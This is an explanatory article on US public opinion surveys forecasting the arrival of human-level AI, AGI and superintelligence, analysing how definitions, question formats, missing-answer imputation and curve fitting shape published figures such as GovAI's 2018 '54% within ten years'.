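# Public survey forecasts of when human-level AI and superintelligence will arrive

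## What are people asked when a survey asks about human-level AI?

Surveys of AI timelines ask people to forecast when machines will match or exceed human ability. Researchers asked specialists long before they asked the public. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie ran in the early 1970s. Surveys of the American public began in 2017 with a small pilot by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who then surveyed 2,000 adults in 2018 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard animals and digital minds, began its AIMS survey in 2021. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute ran a poll, and the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people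 with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

These surveys differ in how they define human-level AI and in how they ask when it will arrive, and either difference can shift answers by years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, estimates that framing alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

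### Which machine?

Three terms come up often. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means, roughly, machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do, though writers use the term loosely. Sarma and colleagues use it for AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to HLMI. Superintelligence (ASI) is well beyond both. Bostrom defines it as an intellect far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest".

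Müller and Bostrom coined "HLMI" for a poll of AI specialists in 2012 and 2013. They wanted a new term because "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" were already associated with particular camps, and they wanted to define it by what the machine does. They defined it as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people have.

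The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), made that definition stricter. It defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The survey asked some respondents a separate question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The two questions are logically very similar, but respondents gave much later dates for the one about occupations.

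Zhang and Dafoe, who had both worked on the researcher survey, asked the public about a standard that is easier for machines to meet. In their 2018 questionnaire, printed in GovAI's *Appendix B*, HLMI exists when machines can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". The researcher survey's definition had "every" instead of "almost all" and included a cost condition. Respondents were told to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. The comparison with the median human, which applies to each task separately, may matter most. The median American cannot remove an appendix or draft a merger agreement, so on a literal reading a machine could meet the standard for surgery while being much worse than a trained surgeon. Few respondents can have read it that way. Most probably pictured something like a competent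 worker, but their answers don't show which standard they applied.

The 2017 pilot used another wording, computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being". In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe mistakenly describe this as the definition from the researcher survey. The pilot's wording omits that definition's "every task" and "more cheaply", which makes it much easier to satisfy. Zhang and Dafoe cite the pilot as a reason to doubt that differences in definition explain the gap between public and expert forecasts, so the mistake weakens that argument.

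The Future of Life Institute poll used much longer descriptions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's report, reproduces them. "Expert-level AI" pursues complex goals independently and can "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". The description gives seven examples, including running a research project from start to finish and teaching a university course. "Superhuman AI" goes significantly beyond the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, which amounts to a definition of superintelligence. Respondents were also given the names of some companies building such systems and told that many AI researchers think the step from Expert-level to Superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Anyone who read this before choosing dates had therefore already seen an opinion about how far apart they might be.

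LEAP's definition of AGI is the most exact of the set. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast whether and when more than half of LEAP's own panelists will agree that such a system exists, which is slightly different from forecasting its arrival. This gives the question a way to be settled, but the panel may not agree until some time after the system arrives.

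At the other extreme, the AIMS questionnaire deliberately did not define "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", though it did define "robots/AIs", "large language models" and "sentience" (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). The Sentience Institute explained that it wanted a baseline of what the public understands by these terms, on which experts do not agree either. That is a fair aim, and a long definition that people skim is not obviously better than none. But two respondents who both answer "five years" may have different things in mind. The public meaning of "AGI" can also change between surveys, so forecasts may shift because people understand the term differently.

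| Survey | Term | Whom the machine must match or beat | At what | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people |
| GovAI, 2018 | HLMI | The median human at each task | Almost all economically relevant tasks | None |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 | AGI, human-level AI, superintelligence | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
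| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Expert-level AI | Skilled human experts | A wide range of tasks | None |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Superhuman AI | The best human performance | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI | The 90th-percentile professional | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Five times human labour |

All else equal, an easier target should get an earlier date, as Grace and colleagues pointed out about their own and older definitions. But the definitions in the table can't be ranked neatly from easiest to hardest, because LEAP's AGI must outperform very good professionals but doesn't have to do manual work, while the 2018 HLMI must also do manual work, but only better than the median person.

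### Four ways to ask "when"

Suppose a pollster wants to know when people expect a robot that can cook any dinner as well as a good home cook.

The pollster might ask a fixed-years question, such as "What is the chance that this robot will exist in 10 years? In 25 years?" GovAI used this form in 2018, with horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years. It lets people express uncertainty, and everyone can answer, since a person who thinks the robot already exists can say 100% throughout and a person who thinks it impossible can say 0%. But the answers don't give a date. If someone says 30% for 10 years and 70% for 25, their estimate reaches 50% somewhere in between, and a researcher has to fit a curve to say where. It is also easy to misread a median answer of 40% for 10 years as meaning that 40% of people expect the robot within 10 years.

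The 2018 answers are also imprecise. The instructions for the question were to set a slider from 0 to 100%, but the answer choices printed with it are seven bands, such as "Somewhat likely: 60-80% chance". Each band's value is its midpoint, so everyone in the 60-80% band counts as 70%.

Surveys often ask specialists the reverse question, "By what year will there be a 50% chance that the robot exists?" This fixed-probabilities version should logically draw on the same beliefs about how the probability changes over time. But Grace and colleagues tried both versions and found that respondents did not treat them as equivalent. The researchers knew of no clear evidence about which was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

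A simpler approach is to ask, "How many years from now will the first such robot exist?" AIMS did this, opening with "If you had to guess". Anyone can answer, and the reply converts directly into a date, but it doesn't show how sure the person is. Someone who is nearly sure and someone who just picked a round number can both answer "ten years".

A pollster can also ask people to choose from a list of time ranges. Bryson Gillette offered 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, 11–20 and more than 20 years, along with "Already exists", "Never" and "Not sure". This format is quick and suits people with only a vague idea of the timing. But it shows only what share of respondents expect the event before each boundary. The "more than 20 years" option groups someone who expects a 25-year wait with someone who expects 400 years, so the average expected wait cannot be calculated. The choice of ranges may also influence answers,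 since four of the five in that poll fall within the next 20 years.

The last kind of question is whether such a robot will ever exist. Our World in Data charts answers to one that has been asked repeatedly in the US. People can answer that most robots have already developed higher intelligence than humans, that robots will be able to in the future, or that they never will, or they can choose "None of these" or "Don't know". Pauketat and colleagues used a variant from the polling firm YouGov, which asks how likely AI is to become more intelligent than people "eventually". These questions measure whether people think it is possible, but they reveal almost nothing about when people expect it, because "in the future" could mean 2030 or 2300.

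### "Never", "already exists" and "don't know"

Most published timelines give a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the ordinary average. Suppose eleven people answer the "how many years" version of the robot question. Two say the robot already exists, four say never, and five answer 5, 10, 15, 30 and 90 years. The median of those five numbers is 15 and the mean is 30, because the answer of 90 raises the mean. The mean is usually higher than the median in forecasts of this sort. Müller and Bostrom explain that nobody can give a date much earlier than now, while their form accepted years up to 5000.

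The other six people are harder to place, and the median depends on how the pollster treats their answers. If the pollster counts "already" as zero years and drops the "nevers", the median is 10. If the pollster still counts "already" as zero but treats "never" as later than any number, the median is 30. Dropping "already" while keeping "never" gives 90. Using a mean doesn't solve the problem, because "never" has no numerical value to average.

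Researchers often exclude respondents who answer "never" when calculating the median year, as Müller and Bostrom did, and as Pauketat and colleagues did for the AIMS medians. The resulting median describes only the people who expect the event to happen, and it is earlier than the median for all respondents would be. LEAP panelists first give the probability that its AGI milestone will come before 2100, and then the year if it does. Because that year assumes the milestone happens, a panelist who gives the milestone a 60% chance and names 2060 as the even-odds year if it happens puts the chance by 2060 at 30%.

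Under LEAP's definition, the answer "already exists" is a factual claim that someone could check. If a questionnaire doesn't define the term, the answer mostly reflects how the respondent understood it, so counting it as a forecast of zero years confuses an interpretation of the term with a prediction.

Surveys differ in how they treat people who have no view. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) let AIMS respondents choose "already", a number or "never", but not "not sure", so people without a view had to produce one. Bryson Gillette kept "Not sure" as a separate category. Zhang and Dafoe offered "I don't know" but, as GovAI's *Appendix A* explains, replaced those answers and any missing ones with the weighted average of the rest, a method called mean imputation. This doesn't change the mean, but it assigns everyone who gave no estimate the same value, and the median can fall on that value.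 Their survey's best-known figure, 54%, is oddly precise because of this step.

### From a panel to a population

All these polls were conducted mainly online, and how a firm recruits respondents matters. Ipsos (2026) recruits its KnowledgePanel from addresses in the US Postal Service's delivery file and provides a device and internet access to households that have none. Many other polls, such as YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), use opt-in panels, whose members signed up themselves.

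Pollsters then try to make the sample resemble the country. For the 2018 survey, GovAI reports that YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them by gender, age, race and education to a target sample from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, keeping 2,000. YouGov then weighted the responses, also accounting for region and 2016 presidential vote. If a group makes up 10% of the sample but 20% of adults, each member counts about twice. Pauketat and colleagues used "raking", which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income all match census figures. Neither method can correct for a trait it doesn't include. If people who join online panels are keener on technology than others of the same age and education, the weighted sample will be too.

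A survey's margin of error measures how much the result might vary by chance, depending on which people were sampled. It doesn't account for whether they understood the question. For a percentage near 50%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of respondents. With 2,000 people that gives 2.2 percentage points, the figure Bryson Gillette report. NORC (2025), the University of Chicago's survey organisation, warns that all opinion research, including its own, carries some error that nobody can measure. Misunderstanding is one source of it. If half the respondents take "artificial general intelligence" to mean a good chatbot, interviewing 200,000 people would shrink the margin to about 0.2 points, but half of them would still be forecasting when a good chatbot will arrive.

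## What did the 2018 survey find, and what does its 54% mean?

YouGov carried out GovAI's survey between 6 and 14 June 2018, and Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* the following January. The forecast was one item in a long questionnaire that also covered privacy, autonomous weapons, trust in technology companies and rivalry with China. Zhang and Dafoe aimed for breadth over depth and recommended interpreting the results cautiously.

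The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of existing by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. GovAI also published separate figures for the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering.

| HLMI exists by | All 2,000: median | All: middle half of answers | All: mean | 195 degree holders: median | Degree holders: middle half | Degree holders: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
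| 2028 | 54% | 30–70% | 54% | 50% | 30–70% | 48% |
| 2038 | 70% | 50–88% | 70% | 70% | 50–88% | 67% |
| 2068 | 88% | 70–97% | 80% | 73% | 50–97% | 69% |

Respondents disagreed widely about whether human-level AI would arrive by 2028. A quarter of the sample put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 70% or more. They were much more confident that it would arrive within fifty years, with 48% of those who gave an answer choosing the top band, "more than 95%".

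The degree holders were more cautious, especially about 2068. Their average rose by 19 points between the 2028 and 2038 questions, but by only two points between 2038 and 2068. Perhaps many of them thought that if the technology hadn't arrived by 2038, it probably never would. With 195 people, some of this could be chance. They are not a sample of AI experts, since a civil engineer counts as much as a machine-learning researcher.

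### Where the 54% comes from

The seven answer bands count as 2.5, 12.5, 30, 50, 70, 87.5 and 97.5%. None of these is 54%, so the median of 54% cannot be any one respondent's answer.

The explanation is the mean imputation set out in GovAI's methodology. For the ten-year question, it applied to the 12.91% of the weighted sample who said "I don't know" and the 0.09% who skipped it. The average that they received can be recomputed from the table of responses GovAI published, by multiplying each band's share of the sample by its value, adding up the results and dividing by the 87.00% who answered:

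(4.46 × 2.5 + 8.19 × 12.5 + 14.84 × 30 + 20.34 × 50 + 21.08 × 70 + 10.69 × 87.5 + 7.40 × 97.5) / 87.00 = 54.1

Now put the whole sample in order, from the lowest forecast to the highest, with the non-answers at 54.1%:

| Answer for ten years | Value | Share of sample | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely (under 5%) | 2.5% | 4.46% | 4.46% |
| Unlikely (5–20%) | 12.5% | 8.19% | 12.65% |
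| Somewhat unlikely (20–40%) | 30% | 14.84% | 27.49% |
| Equally likely as unlikely (40–60%) | 50% | 20.34% | 47.83% |
| "I don't know" or skipped | 54.1% (imputed) | 13.00% | 60.83% |
| Somewhat likely (60–80%) | 70% | 21.08% | 81.91% |
| Likely (80–95%) | 87.5% | 10.69% | 92.60% |
| Very likely (over 95%) | 97.5% | 7.40% | 100.00% |

The median respondent, who is said to predict a 54% chance, is someone who answered "I don't know" or skipped the question.

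Excluding the non-answers leaves 87% of respondents, and the middle person, 43.5 points in, falls in the 40–60% band. GovAI codes that band as 50%, so the median becomes 50%. This is also approximate, because the middle person is about four-fifths of the way through the band. If the people in it were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the median would be nearly 56%. The data support "somewhere around even odds" for the typical person's view, but they are too coarse to support the second digit of 54%.

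The other medians hardly change. At twenty years, the median again falls among the non-answers, which were given an imputed value of 70.4%, while the median of the real answers is 70%. At fifty years, the median is in the 80–95% band with or without the imputed values.

The recomputation does affect the comparison with degree holders. The published medians for 2028 are 54% for people without such a degree and 50% for people with one, but 54% can only be the imputed value. Both medians would very probably be 50% if they included only people who answered. The means, 55% and 48%, are a better guide. The true gap is probably slightly wider, because GovAI assigned the same overall average to non-answerers in both groups. The difference is probably real, since the spread of answers in the full sample suggests that chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points with 195 people.

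Imputing the missing answers leaves the mean at 54.1%. If everyone who gave no answer had thought the chance was in the lowest band, the mean would still be 47%, and if they had all thought it was in the highest band, the mean would be 60%. Whatever these people believed, the 2018 public as a group did not see HLMI within ten years as a remote possibility.

GovAI used mean imputation throughout the survey and says that the written procedures of Donald Green's laboratory at Columbia University informed the decision. Coppock and Green describe those procedures, *Green Lab SOP*, as the default practices of an experimental research group. Mean imputation suits experimenters, who mostly compare averages. It is much less suited to reporting a median, particularly when the available answers are far apart and 13% of the sample ends up in one of the gaps between them.

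### How literally to take the percentages

Earlier in the same survey, each respondent estimated how likely five out of fifteen global risks were to happen within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe report average answers from 45% to 69%, including 49% for the use of weapons of mass destruction, 52% for food crises and 60% for conflict between major countries. The 54% for HLMI is well inside this range. If people tend to answer near or slightly above the middle of the scale when asked about something dramatic that they haven't thought much about, the HLMI question would have produced a similar figure whatever they believed about AI.

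That can't fully explain the answers, because respondents did pay attention to the dates. Their average rises from 54% to 70% to 80% as the horizon lengthens. This increase is therefore better evidence of what they thought than the average at any one horizon.

A few answers make no sense as probabilities. The chance that something will exist within fifty years can't be lower than the chance that it will exist within twenty. Yet 29 people chose "very unlikely" for twenty years and 46 chose it for fifty, so at least 17 people either had no opinion about the shorter period or thought the chance would fall with time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a survey of AI researchers, excluded 12 responses whose probabilities did not rise with time. GovAI's summary figures for the public cover all 2,000 people. Including the inconsistent answers probably changes the averages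 very little, because so few are visible in the totals, though the totals would hide any that cancelled each other out.

The order of the questions may have mattered more. In the printed questionnaire, the forecast comes after a mock news article that told every respondent the US and China were "investing billions of dollars to develop powerful AI systems". Some versions also included warnings from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. If people saw the questions in the printed order, they made their forecasts just after reading about money and urgency. No group made the forecast without reading the article, so the size of any effect is unknown.

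### From three answers to "50% by 2026"

Zhang and Dafoe also reported that Americans see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026. They calculated this date from the same answers as the 54%, but used a different method, taken from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, so that they could plot the public and AI researchers on one chart.

The method starts by drawing a smooth curve through or near each respondent's three answers, to estimate what the person would have said about every other year. The curve comes from the gamma family, which has the formula

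F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*

Here *t* is the number of years from the survey and F(*t*) is the probability that HLMI exists by then. The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer finds the values of *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the person's three answers.

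When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*θ*). If *θ* is 14.4, the chance that HLMI has *not* arrived halves every ten years, so the chance that it has arrived is 50% at ten years, 75% at twenty and 97% at fifty. This fits someone who answered 50%, 70% and 97.5% fairly well, though it is five points too high at twenty years.

The researchers then average the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each calendar year. If three people's curves are at 20%, 50% and 90% in some year, the aggregate forecast for that year is 53%. This gives a single curve for the whole group, and the published figure is the date at which that curve crosses 50%.

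The 2026 date is therefore almost the same finding as the 54%. The mean answer for 2028 was 54%, and the averaged curve has to pass close to that point, so it must cross 50% slightly earlier. The exact year depends on the gamma formula, because nobody answered a question about a period shorter than ten years. A straight line from zero in 2018 to 54% in 2028 would cross 50% in 2027.

The degree holders' mean was 48% at ten years and 67% at twenty, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2029. A modest difference of opinion thus moves the date by about three years.

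GovAI left out the survey weights at this stage because it had problems including them in the bootstrap, which estimates the margin of error by repeatedly redrawing the sample. The omission barely changes the ten-year mean, which is 54.4% without weights (recomputed from the raw counts) and 54.1% with them.

Other features of the method have drawn more criticism. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but generally not three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that some of the curves fitted to a later survey of AI researchers matched two answers closely but missed the third badly. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the group's forecast barely moved. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean moved it much more. In the 2018 public data, the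 median answer for ten years is 50%, so using the median would move the date from 2026 to roughly 2028.

The gamma formula also assumes that HLMI will arrive eventually, since every gamma curve rises towards 100%. As Zhang and colleagues point out, some respondents may believe it might never be achieved. This could distort the far end of the public's curve, but it has little effect on the curve at 2026. Only about 7% of the 2018 sample put the fifty-year chance below 40%.

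### Does the definition explain the early date?

The researchers surveyed in 2016 put the 50% date at about 2061, 35 years after the public's. Their definition was harder to meet, so part of the gap could come from the wording. Zhang and Dafoe doubted this because they thought the gap was too large for the wording to explain and had seen similar results in a pilot.

They ran the pilot on 13 and 14 July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The median answers were a 44% chance of human-level AI by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the survey, Zhang accepted that the researchers' definition was stricter, but said that the pilot had given the public that same definition.

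The printed wording doesn't support this, since people in the pilot were asked only about matching an average person. The wording therefore suggests that Americans gave early dates for two fairly easy targets, but it doesn't show what they would have said about the hard one.

The pilot's figures are also lower than those of 2018 at every horizon, although the AI it described seems at least as easy to achieve. The people, the year and the wording all changed between the two surveys, so the cause is unclear. Respondents may have paid little attention to the definition and forecast whatever they imagined advanced AI to be. That would support Zhang and Dafoe's view that the exact wording mattered little to the public, but it would also make it harder to tell what the public was forecasting. Zhang similarly suggested in the interview that the public may have a different idea from experts of what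 AI is.

Question wording could produce a gap of 35 years, since it has moved experts' forecasts by more than that. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 50% date was 45 years away when the question was about tasks and 122 years away when it was about occupations, a difference of 77 years.

The researcher survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 provides better evidence for Zhang and Dafoe's conclusion. It used a definition much closer to the public's: machines that perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". The 50% date was 2060. When the team used the same method to reanalyse the 2016 answers, which were based on a stricter definition, the date was 2058, so the easier target had not brought the researchers' date forward.

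The comparison is imperfect because three years separate the surveys and most of the respondents were different people. The standards also differ, since "paid to do that task" makes a working surgeon the standard for surgery, while the public's version refers only to the median human. But the two groups' forecasts were still more than thirty years apart when the wording was fairly similar, so "every task" and "more cheaply" probably don't explain most of the gap.

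## What have surveys since 2021 found?

The Sentience Institute surveyed 1,232 US adults for the first wave of AIMS in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. It surveyed another 1,169 for the second wave in April and May 2023, and 1,099 for a supplement on AI safety between May and July. Both main waves asked when AI would become sentient. Only the supplement asked about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, so the best-known AIMS forecasts come from one survey in mid-2023.

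### Two years to AGI

The median forecast was that the first AGI would arrive in two years, and both the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence in five. These medians exclude people who answered "never", but too few did to change the medians much. Far more people said the technology already existed than answered "never". The shares for the first three rows below come from *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, a post by the Sentience Institute, and those for sentient AI come from *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a paper on the AIMS data.

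| First... | Already exists | Never | Gave a number of years (the remainder) | Median, without "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 34% | 2% | 64% | 2 years |
| Human-level AI | 23% | 4% | 73% | 5 years |
| Superintelligence | 24% | 3% | 73% | 5 years |
| Sentient AI (main survey) | 20% | 10% | 70% | 5 years |

The "already" answers count as zero years, which pulls the median down. For AGI, removing the 2% who said "never" leaves 98% of respondents, and the median is the point that splits them into two halves of 49%. The lower half consists of the 34% who said AGI already existed and the 15% with the shortest forecasts, out of the 64% who gave a number. So although the published median is two years, roughly three-quarters of the people who expected AGI in the future thought it would take two years or longer.

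By the same calculation, the five-year median for human-level AI falls about a third of the way up the forecasts. So the gap between the two-year and five-year medians is at least partly due to the extra 11% of people who thought AGI had already been built. People who thought it was still to come may have expected AGI and human-level AI at similar times.

The paper gives a median of five years until sentient AI if answers of "already" count as zero, and ten years among people who expected sentient AI in the future.

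### What did people think the terms meant?

The Sentience Institute deliberately left these terms undefined. It pointed out that even with an agreed definition, researchers would disagree about what evidence shows that a system qualifies. In its post, the institute interprets the medians as a sequence in which AI first becomes general and, shortly afterwards, human-level and superhuman.

It is at least as likely that many respondents didn't distinguish between human-level AI and superintelligence. The answers for the two have the same median and almost the same shares of "already" and "never". Someone who expects human-level AI to improve itself very quickly could sensibly answer "five years" to both questions, but that doesn't explain why 24% thought superintelligence existed in 2023 when only 23% thought human-level AI did. AI that far exceeds the best human performance is also at least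 human-level, so the share for superintelligence should have been clearly lower.

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports a poll that suggests what people might have had in mind. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,052 US adults between 8 and 19 March 2023. Asked which abilities would put an AI on a par with people, 47% chose holding a conversation with a human, which ChatGPT could already do, 43% chose creativity and 40% chose discovering a new scientific idea. When asked which animal's intelligence was closest to that of the most advanced AI, 29% said a human adult.

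In the same poll, 28% said that human-level AGI had already arrived, while only 29% thought AI would be able to produce a new scientific discovery within ten years. Unless these were nearly all the same people, some respondents believed that human-level AI already existed but did not expect AI to be able to make a discovery within a decade. Those views are consistent if "human-level" means roughly as capable as an ordinary person, since most people never make a scientific discovery. LEAP's definition is much more demanding, since it requires AI to outperform very good professionals.

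Respondents who answer "already exists" don't always mean a chatbot. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, about 20% thought some AI was already sentient, but only 10% thought ChatGPT was. The others presumably had a different system in mind, real or imagined.

The lack of a "not sure" option in AIMS also encouraged people to give a date. In the main 2023 sample, 90% either said sentient AI already existed or gave a number of years until it would. On a separate question about whether AI could ever be sentient, which did include a "not sure" option, only 38% said yes, 38% were not sure and 24% said no. Just 10% had answered "never" to the question about years, so at least 14% of the sample said both that AI could never be sentient and that it already was or would be. The lack of a "not sure" option may also explain why so few people answered "never" for AGI and superintelligence.

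### Did ChatGPT bring the dates forward?

Sentient AI is the only one of the four milestones that AIMS asked about both before and after ChatGPT. The median forecast for its arrival fell from ten years in 2021 to five in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) says the median fell by three years, which doesn't match the medians it reports, and that the change was not statistically significant. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports significant changes in the share answering "already", the share answering "never" and the median among people who expected sentient AI in the future. Both analyses can be right because they concern different quantities.

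The comparison between 2021 and 2023 is less reliable because the way people entered their answers changed. In 2021, respondents typed 0 if they thought sentient AI would never exist and −1 if they thought it already did. The 2023 survey swapped the codes. Pauketat and colleagues call this a minor wording change, but it could have increased the "already" share and reduced the "never" share even if nobody had changed their mind. People might naturally type 0 to mean "zero years from now", and anyone who did so without checking the instructions would have been counted as "never" in 2021 but correctly as "already" in 2023.

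People probably did come to see sentient AI as more likely between 2021 and 2023. The average estimate in AIMS of the chance of sentient AI within 100 years rose significantly, to 64%, and the swapped codes can't have affected that question. But answers to the AIMS question about whether any existing AI was sentient ("yes", "no" or "not sure") did not change significantly. It is much harder to say how much sooner people expected sentient AI.

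A third wave followed in November and December 2024. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared 1,099 adults from the usual survey panels with 1,510 from Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. In the usual sample, 17% thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% on Prolific. The Prolific sample was better educated and much more familiar with AI. In that sample, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the usual sample. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions, even though the researchers had chosen Prolific's "Representative Sample" option.

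The median forecast depends heavily on how many people say "already". If one recruitment method brings in fewer of them, the median date will be later, even if everyone else gives the same answers.

### Polls that offer a list of dates

Public First asked people to choose from ranges of years. The summary of its 2023 US report says that respondents "on average" expected human-level AGI between 2023 and 2029, and that 28% thought it had already happened. But later the report gives a median of 2030–2039 and says that 21% thought it had already happened.

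The later passage was probably left over from the British version of the report. Public First gives 2030–2039 as the average answer in its UK poll. The US report also says that the results were weighted by "region and social grade", and social grade is a British system for classifying households by occupation. The data tables for the US poll, from Public First (2023), instead list race, education and state among the weighting variables. The summary's figures are therefore more likely to be the American ones.

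*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, reports that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before. The question used a fixed date rather than a number of years from now, so the similar percentages mean that the public's expected date had barely changed. Yet 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, up from 42%. Some people may have been surprised by the technology without changing their forecast, or they may never have connected the two questions.

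The 56% figure also makes the 2023–2029 average look less representative. If the 56% includes the 28% who said human-level AI already existed, only another 28% expected it before 2040. At least 22 of those 28 points would have to fall in 2023–2029 for the median respondent in the whole sample to be in that range. That is possible, but Public First more likely calculated the average without people who said "don't know" or "never". In that case, the average describes only Americans who had a date in mind, and they may have been much more inclined than the rest to expect human-level AI soon.

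The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI to be developed within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute introduces the first figure as the view of "the majority", although 49% is slightly less than a majority.

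It also doesn't say whether these shares include people who chose "Already exists". They probably do, because otherwise nearly half the sample would have picked "1–2 years" from the eight options. If so, and if the percentages are of everyone surveyed, the median American expected expert-level AI in just over two years and superhuman AI in just over five.

Bryson Gillette report that few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, despite introductory text about such a rapid step. The dates fit this, since the two 49% marks are three years apart. The pollsters describe the expected wait for superhuman AI as "much longer", while the institute calls it "slightly farther off".

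The text could still have influenced the dates by naming large companies that were working on both technologies. Every respondent read it, so the poll can't show what dates they would have given without it.

Their confidence also depended on the question. Bryson Gillette reports that very few people chose "never" when asked for a date. But when asked how development would turn out, 15% thought that expert-level AI would be prevented and 23% thought that superhuman AI would be. Among people who scored well on a quiz about current AI capabilities, 86% expected expert-level AI to be developed, compared with 59% of those who scored badly.

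The AIMS medians for AGI and superintelligence are also two and five years. Taken literally, these answers mean that Americans expected AGI in 2025 when asked in 2023, and expert-level AI in 2027 when asked in 2025. The match could be a coincidence, since the surveys used different terms, answer formats and samples. But it would also appear if people thought of advanced AI as "a couple of years away" whatever the year or definition. A question that names calendar years, like Public First's, can better show whether the expected date is moving.

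### Whether AI will overtake people

Most of YouGov's questions, including its robot-intelligence tracker, which began in 2021, don't mention dates. YouGov also gave no date when it asked in April 2023 and March 2024 whether AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. In the 2024 poll, 44% said this was likely and 14% said AI was already more intelligent.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 US adults on 14 April 2023, partly to replicate YouGov's poll. It also asked how likely AI was to exceed human intelligence. Its question about human extinction used time horizons of 10 and 50 years.

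In YouGov's poll, 14% said that AI more intelligent than people already existed. This is well below the 24% in AIMS who said that superintelligence already existed, even though YouGov's standard is easier to meet. This may be partly because YouGov described the idea in ordinary words, while AIMS used a technical term without explaining it and had no "not sure" option.

In a 2026 YouGov survey, 33% of people rated AI better than the average person and 29% rated it worse. The 2018 definition of HLMI also compares AI with the average person, but it requires AI to be better at almost every task. Someone could therefore rate AI better overall and still think it falls short of HLMI.

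Answers to this kind of question can be inconsistent. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 64% thought it likely that AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can. The figures add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of respondents must have said both were likely.

That isn't strictly a contradiction. An AI could match people at every intellectual task without exceeding them at any. Some respondents may also think human intelligence includes things like wisdom or emotional understanding, which they wouldn't call intellectual tasks. And "likely" leaves room for doubt, so an unsure person can call two outcomes likely even if they are hard to reconcile.

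But a quarter of Americans probably don't have a settled view that AI will catch up with people at everything and then stop. Computers already exceed people at arithmetic and chess, and a machine that could do all human intellectual work would presumably do much of it faster. A simpler explanation is that people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The AIMS supplement tested for this with a question about regulation. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it.

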